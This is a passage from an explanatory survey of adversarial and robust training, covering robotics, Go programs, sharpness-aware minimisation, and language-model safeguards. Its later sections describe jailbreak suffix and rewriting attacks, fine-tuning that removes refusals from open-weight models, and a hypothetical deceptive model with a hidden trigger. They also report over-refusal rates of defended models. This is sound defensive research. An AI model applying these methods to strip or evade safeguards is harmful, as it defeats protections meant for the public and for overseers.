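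A planner can avoid some of this caution by modelling the common causes of uncertainty. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) makes all the transition probabilities depend on a few underlying factors, so the adversary cannot disturb each state independently, but the planner has to know what the factors are. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the robust Bellman equation still holds for compact uncertainty sets based on such factors.

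### An adversary that applies forces

A robot's joints can take a continuous range of positions and speeds, so a planner cannot list every state and solve these equations exactly. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) instead trained a second agent to find harmful disturbances. They reasoned that many errors in a simulator act like extra forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, an extra force opposes the motion of the robot's feet. A robot that can withstand the second agent's disturbances should therefore cope better when the real friction or mass differs from the simulated value.

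The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. Training improves the robot's policy for a while with the adversary fixed, then improves the adversary's policy with the robot fixed, and repeats. If the adversary never changed, the robot might learn to resist only that adversary's behaviour.

Pinto and colleagues used five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, and making a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah" move forward. The adversary pushed on particular points, such as the feet. In the pole task, it learned to push in the direction of travel when the cart was already moving fast, so that the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up. The table gives the average reward of the best policy from each method when nothing disturbed the robot.

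| Task | Ordinary training | Training with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Robust training therefore caused almost no loss of performance in undisturbed conditions here, whereas robust image classifiers lose considerable clean accuracy. This is probably because ordinary training on these tasks was already unreliable, and the adversary provided useful practice on hard cases. When Pinto and colleagues changed the mass or friction after training, the adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their reward. These tests were also in simulation, so they provide only indirect evidence about real robots.

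The developer has to choose how much force the adversary can apply. With no force, the method is ordinary training. Very large forces make learning unstable and can prevent the robot from ever completing the task.

### Domain randomisation

A simpler method, domain randomisation, draws the simulator's friction, mass and other settings at random for each training run and maximises the average reward. This prepares the agent for varied conditions but does not optimise for the worst case.

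In the earlier example, suppose the simulator draws the chance of success uniformly between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent can't observe it. The average chance is 0.45, so the risky action is worth 4.5 and the agent plays safe, as a robust planner would. If the range extends to 0.8, the average chance rises to 0.55 and the agent takes the risky action. The robust planner still plays safe, because the worst case is still 0.3.

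*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) tests more directly how much the worst case matters. Its method learns from recorded data, keeping a set of models of the environment and training the policy against the worst of them. Replacing the worst model with a randomly chosen one markedly reduced performance, which suggests that training on a variety of models wasn't enough by itself.

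### Minimax regret

An adversary that places walls in a maze and is trained to make the agent fail can block the way to the goal, and the agent learns nothing from such a maze. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) instead train the adversary to maximise the agent's regret, the difference between the best achievable reward in an environment and the reward the agent gets.

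In the example with two actions, if the chance of success is 0.3, playing safe is best, with an expected reward of 5, and taking the risk has a regret of 2. If the chance is 0.6, taking the risk is best, with an expected reward of 6, and playing safe has a regret of 1. Playing safe has the lower maximum regret, and taking the risk a third of the time lowers it further, to 2/3. If we add an environment in which both actions give a reward of 0, every policy has a worst-case reward of 0, so the pure worst-case objective no longer favours any of them. Every policy also has a regret of 0 in that environment, so adding it doesn't change the minimax-regret choice.

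The best achievable reward is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, the antagonist. Their method, PAIRED, repeats four steps:

1. The adversary designs an environment.
2. The agent and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The training program estimates regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the agent's average reward.
4. It updates the adversary and antagonist to raise this number, and the agent to lower it.

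Both agents get the same reward in an impossible maze, so the adversary gets nothing. If faster solutions earn more, regret is highest in the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the agent can't, so the mazes become harder as the agent improves.

Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes not used in training. In the two hardest, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained against a pure worst-case adversary did so in 10% and 0%, and agents trained with domain randomisation in 0% of attempts in both mazes. In a version of the hopper task, the pure adversary drove the agent's reward to zero once the forces it could apply were no longer limited, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

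If training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly respond as well as they can to the agent, the agent's policy minimises the maximum regret. But training may not converge, and the antagonist is an imperfect substitute for the best policy. For example, if neither the agent nor the antagonist solves a solvable maze, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze.

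*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) applies the idea to agents that learn the wrong goal. In the paper's example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so average-case training might not correct this. An adversary that maximises regret would keep moving the cheese until the mouse learned to look for it.

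If a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its expected reward is provably within ε of the best possible for any mix of the mazes. This holds because the agent can see the whole maze, so some policy has zero regret in all of them. In the experiments, domain randomisation produced agents with the wrong goal, and regret-based methods did so less often but did not eliminate the problem. The approach also depends on the developer being able to generate the unusual mazes and reward the right behaviour in them, because a wrong reward there would teach the wrong goal more thoroughly.

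### Go programs and newly trained opponents

In a game, the uncertainty set contains the strategies an opponent might use. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to exploit KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. This opponent, which amateurs could beat, won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. It used a "cyclic attack", in which KataGo forms a ring of stones and fails to detect that the ring is in danger of capture. KataGo had this weakness even though Go should be a favourable case for robust training. The best programs are much stronger than people, an opponent can make only legal moves, and playing perfectly already means playing well against every opponent.

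*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added practice games that started from cyclic positions. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of iterated training, alternately training KataGo to beat the latest opponent and the opponent to beat the new KataGo. They also trained a new program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the weakness came from the architecture.

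The table gives the results of opponents trained to beat the defended programs. A program plays better when it searches more positions before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 512 positions per move.

| Defence | New opponent | Positions searched by the program | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Non-cyclic attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
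| More practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Opponent from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against the attacks used in training. The December 2023 network never lost to the original opponent, and the network from the ninth round beat all the opponents from earlier rounds. But training new opponents took fairly little computation. The non-cyclic attacker needed 6% of the computation used to train its target, and the separately trained opponent in the table needed less than 5%. Most of the successful attacks were still cyclic, with a different shape of ring or different stones inside it. People found these variants no harder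 to defend against, but KataGo's training had not generalised to them.

Training against a few strategies sampled from a large set therefore gave little protection against the unsampled ones. Language models trained against attacker models have the same problem. Adversarial training of image classifiers samples far more densely, because PGD can produce a new perturbation for every image in every batch. In Go, each new attack required its own long training run. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, and the whole process covered only nine rounds.

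The experiment is therefore better evidence against training on a few attacks than against adversarial training in general. Tseng and colleagues think a large and varied enough set of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The defences also had some effect, since the separately trained opponent rarely won once KataGo searched 4,096 positions.

### Alternatives to sampling the worst case

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, raise the same objection to training on sampled simulators, that the worst dynamics may lie between the samples. They instead let an adversary change the simulator's probabilities, up to a limit on the KL divergence. As with the tilted loss for population shift, finding the worst case then requires searching for only one number, η, the inverse of the earlier parameter τ. A larger η gives more weight to bad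 outcomes. In the example with two actions, a limit of about 0.13 lets the adversary lower the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.3.

Simply taking the worst of ten equally likely next states would be much more cautious, with a divergence of about 2.3.

Kim and Sreenath train a small network to predict η for each situation, which avoids solving for it at every step. They also use a group of simulators with different physical settings, and more often run those in which the current policy does badly. They report better results than earlier robust methods when the dynamics differ from those in training, without losing performance in the training conditions.

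This removes the need to find the worst distribution by sampling, but reweighting still cannot add outcomes the simulators never produce. If every simulator has a dry floor, neither η nor the choice of simulators will prepare the robot for a wet one.

Other researchers object to training for the worst case. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls this approach overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an enemy, and points to methods that average over a chosen quantile of the plausible dynamics. Like the softer objective for image classifiers, this averaging suits uncertain physics better than a deliberate opponent.

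## Training against changes to a model's weights

In the cases so far, the adversary changes the model's inputs, population or environment. It can also change the model's weights. Training against tiny weight changes can help a model do better on new data, even if nobody will ever alter the finished weights. Much larger changes can simulate what happens when someone downloads a released model and trains its safeguards away.

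### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Two networks with the same training loss may react very differently to a small change in their weights. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, look for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Their method, SAM, solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta+\delta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$$

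The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights. PGD training finds a separate disturbance for each image, but here a single δ has to raise the average loss. The sharpness at θ is the worst average loss in the ball minus the loss at θ.

A theorem motivates this objective. With high probability, and under some technical conditions, the loss on the whole population is at most the worst training loss in the ball plus a term that grows with ‖θ‖²/ρ².

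To find the worst nearby weights, SAM treats the loss as linear within the ball. The best move for the adversary is then to go the full distance ρ along the gradient g, which gives δ = ρg/‖g‖₂. If g = (3, 4), its length is 5, and a radius of 0.05 gives a disturbance of (0.03, 0.04). The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 3 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.25. Each training step has four parts:

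1. Compute the gradient on a batch of examples.
2. Rescale it to length ρ and add it to the weights.
3. Compute a new gradient at the shifted weights.
4. Go back to the original weights and take an ordinary step with the new gradient.

Suppose the loss is 50a² + b²/2 and the two weights are a = 0.03 and b = 4. The gradient is (3, 4), as above, and the disturbance moves the weights to (0.06, 4.04), where the gradient is (6, 4.04). SAM therefore moves a, the weight along which the loss curves more sharply, twice as far as ordinary training would, and moves b only 1% further.

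The second gradient roughly doubles the computation in each step. Foret and colleagues therefore let ordinary training on CIFAR run for up to twice as many passes through the data and kept its better result. The table gives error on test images. For ImageNet, it uses the best result over the training lengths tried.

| Data and network | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 3.5% | 2.4% |
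| CIFAR-10, wide network with strong data augmentation | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, wide network with strong data augmentation | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100, larger and heavily regularised network | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet, 50-layer network | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ImageNet, 152-layer network | 20.3% | 18.4% |

Training against changes to a model's weights improves accuracy on unaltered images, whereas training against altered images usually lowers it. The gain is small where other regularisation is already strong. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method of this kind, also reduces overfitting in long runs. When training was extended from 200 to 400 passes through ImageNet, a 101-layer network's error rose from 20.9% to 22.3% with ordinary training but fell from 19.4% to 19.0% with SAM.

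The results with wrong labels are more surprising, because worst-case training often gives bad records more influence. When Foret and colleagues randomised 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 26.2% with ordinary training and 77.9% with SAM. SAM's adversary cannot make a mislabelled image count for more in the average loss. Perhaps memorising wrong labels also requires finely tuned weights, which SAM penalises, though the experiment does not test this.

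### Disturbing images and weights together

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) adds a weight disturbance ν to the adversarial training of image classifiers:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\nu\in V}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+\nu,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

The set V limits the change in each layer's weights to a small fraction of their size. In practice, the developer attacks the images, then shifts the weights to raise the loss on the attacked images. The developer then computes the gradient at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original weights.

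Training against weight changes seems to help mainly by reducing robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robustness on new images during long adversarial training. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes most of the method's gain to this effect. Small weight disturbances somewhat improved the best robustness reached during training, but large ones reduced it markedly. According to the paper, robustness fell because withstanding weight changes takes up capacity that the network could have used to withstand image changes.

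### Whether flatness explains the gains

SAM finds flatter minima. In one wide network, Foret and colleagues measured a maximum curvature of about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. From a minimum, moving the weights a distance ρ in the most curved direction raises the loss by about half the curvature times ρ². For ρ = 0.05, the increase is 0.03 for the ordinary network and about 0.001 for the SAM network. But SAM lowered both sharpness and test error, so these results alone cannot establish that one caused the other.

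The argument for flat minima dates back to work by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s. The loss surface for new data is slightly shifted from the one for the training data, which raises the loss little in a wide valley but can raise it a lot in a narrow one. In 2017 Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test results. Foret and colleagues also cite a 2019 comparison of 40 measures, in which one based on sharpness correlated best with generalisation.

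Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. For example, a tiny network that computes b × ReLU(ax) gives the same output for every input whether its weights (a, b) are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), so both versions generalise equally well. But if the correct output at x = 1 is 1, the highest squared error within a distance of 0.05 of the weights is about 0.005 for (1, 1) and 0.25 for (10, 0.1), which makes the second version look about 50 times sharper.

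Measuring each change relative to the size of the weight removes this problem. If both weights can grow by 5%, the output can rise to 1.1025 in either version. A later variant called adaptive SAM uses a relative measure like this, and the layer-by-layer limit in adversarial weight perturbation has a similar effect. The objection therefore shows that good generalisation does not require flatness in the ordinary sense, but it leaves open whether a better measure would predict generalisation.

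Later evidence mostly weakens the case for a link between flatness and generalisation. In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested sharpness measures, including ones unaffected by rescaling, on modern networks. Sharpness often failed to correlate with generalisation and instead tracked training settings such as the step size. In several cases, sharper models did better on data from a different distribution than the training data. In the same year, Kaiyue Wen, Zhiyuan Li and Tengyu Ma showed that some of the flattest two-layer networks generalise badly, and that sharpness-minimising algorithms can still find networks that generalise well.

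SAM's results also fit the theorem poorly. The theorem concerns one disturbance for the whole training set, but Foret and colleagues got better test results by computing a separate disturbance for each small group of examples. Sharpness measured on small groups also predicted generalisation better. SAM's gains on image tasks are well supported, but flatness is at best part of the reason for them.

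### Simulating someone who removes the safeguards

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and sometimes to lose hazardous knowledge. If they release the weights, anyone can undo this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a small data set. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put simulated fine-tuning inside the training objective. Their method, TAR, has a term for safety after tampering and another for ordinary usefulness:

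$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here A is a simulated attack drawn from a chosen collection, and A(θ) denotes the weights it produces. The loss L_TR is low if the tampered model is still safe. L_retain combines the usual language-modelling loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's internal representations of that text. The formula averages over attacks, so it is not strictly a worst-case objective, although each attack is a search for harmful weights.

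TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. When the goal is to restrict knowledge, this safeguard pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text towards random vectors. Each simulated attack then fine-tunes the model for 64 steps on one of several mixtures of data. TAR measures L_TR at points along the way, so a single run represents attacks of many lengths. Differentiating through the whole run would take a lot of computation, so TAR computes the gradient at the tampered weights and applies it to the original ones, much as SAM does with its shifted weights.

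The choice of safety loss matters a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's loss, the loss exploded in the first few steps of the attack and then recovered. Maximising entropy, which means making the model's predictions on hazardous text as uncertain as possible, worked better and eventually kept the simulated attacker's loss high throughout the run. For refusals, they used a loss that rewards the tampered model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

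SAM and TAR share the same outer structure, but TAR needs a much more thorough inner search. SAM takes one step of length about 0.05, which requires a second gradient computation. TAR has no fixed radius, and its 750 updates for knowledge restriction involve 48,000 simulated fine-tuning steps. A crude search is good enough for SAM if test accuracy improves, because no adversary will look for the worst point in the ball. But an attacker who has the weights of a TAR-trained model can try many fine-tuning runs and keep the most successful, so a single unprotected route is enough to defeat the defence.

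### TAR's reported results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%. They averaged the accuracy after tampering over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Among the main alternatives, LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, had the lowest accuracy after tampering.

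| Subject | Original model | LLMU, after tampering | TAR, before tampering | TAR, after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

This training also lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. After training on economics texts, the biosecurity version improved from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, while its accuracy on hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

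TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to elicit harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The TAR model's score on a ten-point test of conversation also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

The protection also depended heavily on which attacks were simulated in training. Adding one more kind lowered biosecurity accuracy from 58.7% to 29.7% after the corresponding test attacks. This is encouraging for a developer who knows which attacks to add, but it suggests that omitting others could be equally serious.

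### Independent tests of durability

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, which pushes harmful representations towards noise. They repeated three of TAR's original biosecurity tests five times each, changing only the random seed. The published figures fell within the range of their results, but in every test the attack's most successful run restored accuracy to more than 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. RepNoise also failed in some repeated runs. Small changes to the tests made both defences look even weaker.

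Average results can hide such failures. The original TAR evaluation used 28 attacks, most of them variants of one procedure, and only two were of the most effective kind. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 60%, the average is 27.5%, even though an attacker could reach 60% with either of those two.

Qi and colleagues also found that much of the supposedly removed knowledge was still in the model, since they could recover it without teaching the hazardous material again. TAR seemed to work partly by obstructing particular fine-tuning procedures, much as obfuscated gradients obstruct attacks on image classifiers. The first version of Tamirisa and colleagues' paper had reported resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. In a revised version, they corrected errors in their data and random seeds and confirmed that protection varied between runs at 1,000 steps, though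 they still found it consistent at 500.

A broader test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), was no more favourable. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, tuning each attack separately and counting only those that left the model's general abilities largely intact. Every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 after at least one attack. The published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than that of its unprotected counterpart, but its accuracy on a general knowledge test was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the counterpart. Part of that gap came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it slightly lowered one model's average harmfulness after malicious tampering and had no effect in the other two.

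Some defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. After tuning, a variant of TAR reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.39 to 0.22. Tamper-resistant training may therefore help against casual or accidental damage, even though it does not stop a determined attacker.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering expensive. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines resistance accordingly, as the number of steps before the attacker's expected loss reaches a target ε:

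$$\tau=\min\big\{t:\ \mathbb{E}[L_{\mathrm{attack}}(\theta_t)]\le\varepsilon\big\}$$

Here θ_t is the set of weights after t steps of a specified attack. A different attack can give a much smaller τ, so a high τ for one attack does not guarantee protection against others. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports fundamental limits on safeguards that slow the attacker's training, and suggests that cryptographic methods and changes to the architecture are more promising.

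### Filtering the pre-training data

The main rival approach keeps hazardous material out of the data the model first learns from, instead of simulating an attacker. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as post-training defences withstood in the same tests. The models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

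O'Brien and colleagues did not include TAR, citing the computation it requires and the problems found in earlier evaluations, so their results do not directly compare the two methods. Their largest attacks also took only about 17 hours on two processors. A model that never learned a fact can still use it if somebody supplies it in a document. Adding a post-training defence helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

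Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserves more harmless text. It also notes that most frontier laboratories already do some basic filtering. By November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) described filtering as one of the most durable defences, but recommended combining it with others.

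Filtering and active suppression can also work together. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents. The table shows how much medical text their largest model (about a billion parameters) needed before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

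| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

With suppression, an attacker needed about 20 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge as with document filtering alone, and there was little effect on how well the model predicted general text. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so it may keep growing with model size. These figures are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured how the model answered questions instead of how well it predicted text. The attacker still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion on which Glarou and Jaggi trained the model.

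## Language models trained against perturbed internal representations

Most people who attack a language model cannot change its weights, but they can reword a harmful request to get past its refusals. Adversarial training is an obvious defence, though the method used for images does not transfer directly to language models.

PGD changes an input in small steps, but text is made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which cannot be changed by small amounts. If an attacker adds 20 tokens to the end of a request and the vocabulary has 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. A standard suffix search runs the model hundreds of thousands of times to produce one attack.

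A language model's output is also harder to score than an image classifier's. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so a loss on the correct label covers every mistake. A harmful reply can take many forms, and making one of them less likely may leave the others unchanged. A model could avoid them all by refusing every request, so the objective also has to reward useful answers.

In 2024 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against suffix attacks using R2D2, a method that saves time by reusing and refining old suffixes. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) put the time for one R2D2 weight update at about 26 minutes on a single processor, compared with 3.2 seconds for their own method. Their method searches over embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its tokens. Embeddings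 can change by any amount, so PGD works on them, as it does on the numbers that pass between later layers. But a disturbed embedding usually matches no token, so the model is mostly trained on inputs that no user could type. Developers hope that this training will also help it withstand attacks made of real text.

### Relaxed adversarial training

The idea that the adversary need not produce a real input comes from AI alignment research. Paul Christiano proposed training an adversary to find inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably, but some of those inputs may be impossible to create during training. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives Christiano's example of a deceptive model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The adversary has no practical way to find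 these factors, even though the model can check them with one multiplication.

Christiano's solution was to let the adversary describe the input instead of producing it. The description, called a pseudo-input, could be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". If a bad pseudo-input exists, the adversary should be able to find it easily, but a good model should still be able to behave acceptably on all of them. These requirements conflict. If the adversary may describe "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", no model can pass. Hubinger's version therefore takes into account how likely each description α is to come true:

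$$\max_{\alpha}\ \Pr(\alpha\text{ occurs in use})\times\Pr(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha)$$

A situation with a 1% chance of arising, and a 50% chance of causing bad behaviour if it does, adds a penalty of 0.5%. The second probability is harder to estimate, because an overseer has to predict what the model would do in a situation that nobody can create. Hubinger expects that prediction to depend heavily on tools for inspecting the model's internals.

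Latent adversarial training trains a model against disturbances to its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If seeing the factors of RSA-2048 would put a deceptive model into a certain internal state, an adversary that can alter activations might produce that state without the factors. The limit on the size of the disturbance matters a great deal, because an adversary with full control of the activations could make any model misbehave.

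In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues applied training against perturbed internal representations to several tasks, including text generation. They did not aim their attack at any particular output. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, training against it made models more likely to forget triggers planted in their training data, but only in some cases. Later that year, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published a targeted version, in which the attack steers the activations towards specific harmful behaviour.

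### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues' method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), disturbs only the embeddings of the prompt. Each harmful request x in the training data comes with a harmful reply h and a refusal r, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". Ten steps of PGD look for the disturbance δ that makes h most likely, and each token's embedding can move by at most ε. With e(x) for the embeddings of x, training then solves

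$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid e(x)+\delta)+\log p_\theta(h\mid e(x)+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid u)\big]$$

The first term moves the model towards the refusal and the second moves it away from the harmful reply. The third preserves usefulness by training on ordinary requests u with good answers y, using seven ordinary requests for every harmful one. The attack maximises the probability of h rather than the whole loss, so this is not quite a min-max problem.

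If the refusal has a probability of 0.5 under attack and the harmful reply 0.2, the first two terms add up to 0.69 − 1.61 = −0.92. Reducing the harmful reply's probability to 0.002 lowers the total by 4.6, and further reductions lower it without limit. In early experiments the harmful reply's term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore made each of the first two terms nearly flat beyond a threshold.

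Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It adapts a technique for learning from preferences between pairs of replies, and minimises the average of

$$\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid e(x)+\delta)}{p_0(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(h\mid e(x)+\delta)}{p_0(h\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

where p₀ is the original model, which sees the request without the disturbance. With β = 0.25, the target 1/(2β) is 2. The odds of the refusal over the harmful reply should then be e², or about 7.4, times as high under attack as they originally were without one. Going beyond the target raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting into refusing everything.

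### Results on five models

The table shows results for five open models before and after CAT. The knowledge test is multiple choice, and the conversation score is out of 10. The last column shows results when another language model rewrites the harmful request.

| Model and parameters | Knowledge test | Conversation | Suffix attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | 38.9% / 38.3% | 5.8 / 4.6 | 70% / 5% | 27.5% / 15% |
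| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 69.4% / 67.3% | 8.1 / 7.4 | 25% / 5% | 40% / 40% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 54.3% / 50.7% | 6.7 / 5.8 | 87.5% / 17.5% | 90% / 77.5% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 60.3% / 56.7% | 7.3 / 5.5 | 75% / 5% | 87.5% / 10% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 43.2% / 43.0% | 6.3 / 6.0 | 42.5% / 5% | 0% / 0% |

Training on disturbed embeddings helps models resist real suffix attacks, even though these attacks were absent from training. The benefit depends on the disturbance. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no disturbance, the success rate of suffix attacks fell by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 points for normal CAPO. Embedding attacks with no size limit still broke every model they checked, which suggests that the models' robustness did not come merely from obscured gradients.

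Protection against rewritten requests was much less consistent, which is unsurprising because a rewritten request is far from the original in embedding space. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles are about 1.41 times that length apart, while the training radius for the 7-billion-parameter models was 5 to 7.5% of the average embedding's length. There is therefore usually no other token within the training radius of a token's embedding. CAPO did better, reducing the success rate of rewriting attacks to 0% on Phi-3-mini and 7.5% on Mistral, but its version of Mistral answered only 64% of a set of harmless requests.

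Each attack's success rate is based on only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 percentage points. Even if all 40 attacks fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under embedding attacks and suffix attacks, but it appears to come from only four versions of Gemma.

### Refusals of harmless requests

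Standard tests can easily miss over-refusal. R2D2's training data contained harmful requests phrased as commands, and the resulting model partly learned to refuse the phrasing itself. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style, including one about how to kill a Linux process. The R2D2 model answered 42.5% of them. After CAT, Zephyr answered 97.5%, but Phi-3-mini answered only 65%.

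Test results also depend on formatting. A chat system puts special markers around the user's message, but researchers usually run knowledge tests without them, and a model may refuse much more often when they are present. With the markers added, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 ordinary knowledge questions and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. A developer who tests safety with the markers and usefulness without them can therefore miss refusals that make the model less useful.

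A harder test, XSTest, has 250 harmless requests designed to expose over-refusal. Models that answer nearly all of the 40 simple requests can do badly on it.

### Adding real prompts

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines perturbed embeddings with real rewritten prompts. In about half of the training batches, it rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then runs PGD on the embeddings of the rewritten version. In the other batches, it runs PGD on the embeddings of the original request. The uncertainty set is therefore a collection of small balls around many real prompts instead of one ball around the original.

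They also changed how to score a defence. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 10% of harmful requests. If they succeed on the same requests, the model is unsafe on 10% of them, but if they succeed on different ones, it is unsafe on 30%. The average is 10% either way. An attacker can try everything, so Dékány and colleagues count a request as broken if at least one attack works:

$$\text{at-least-one success rate}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{a}\,s_a(x_i)$$

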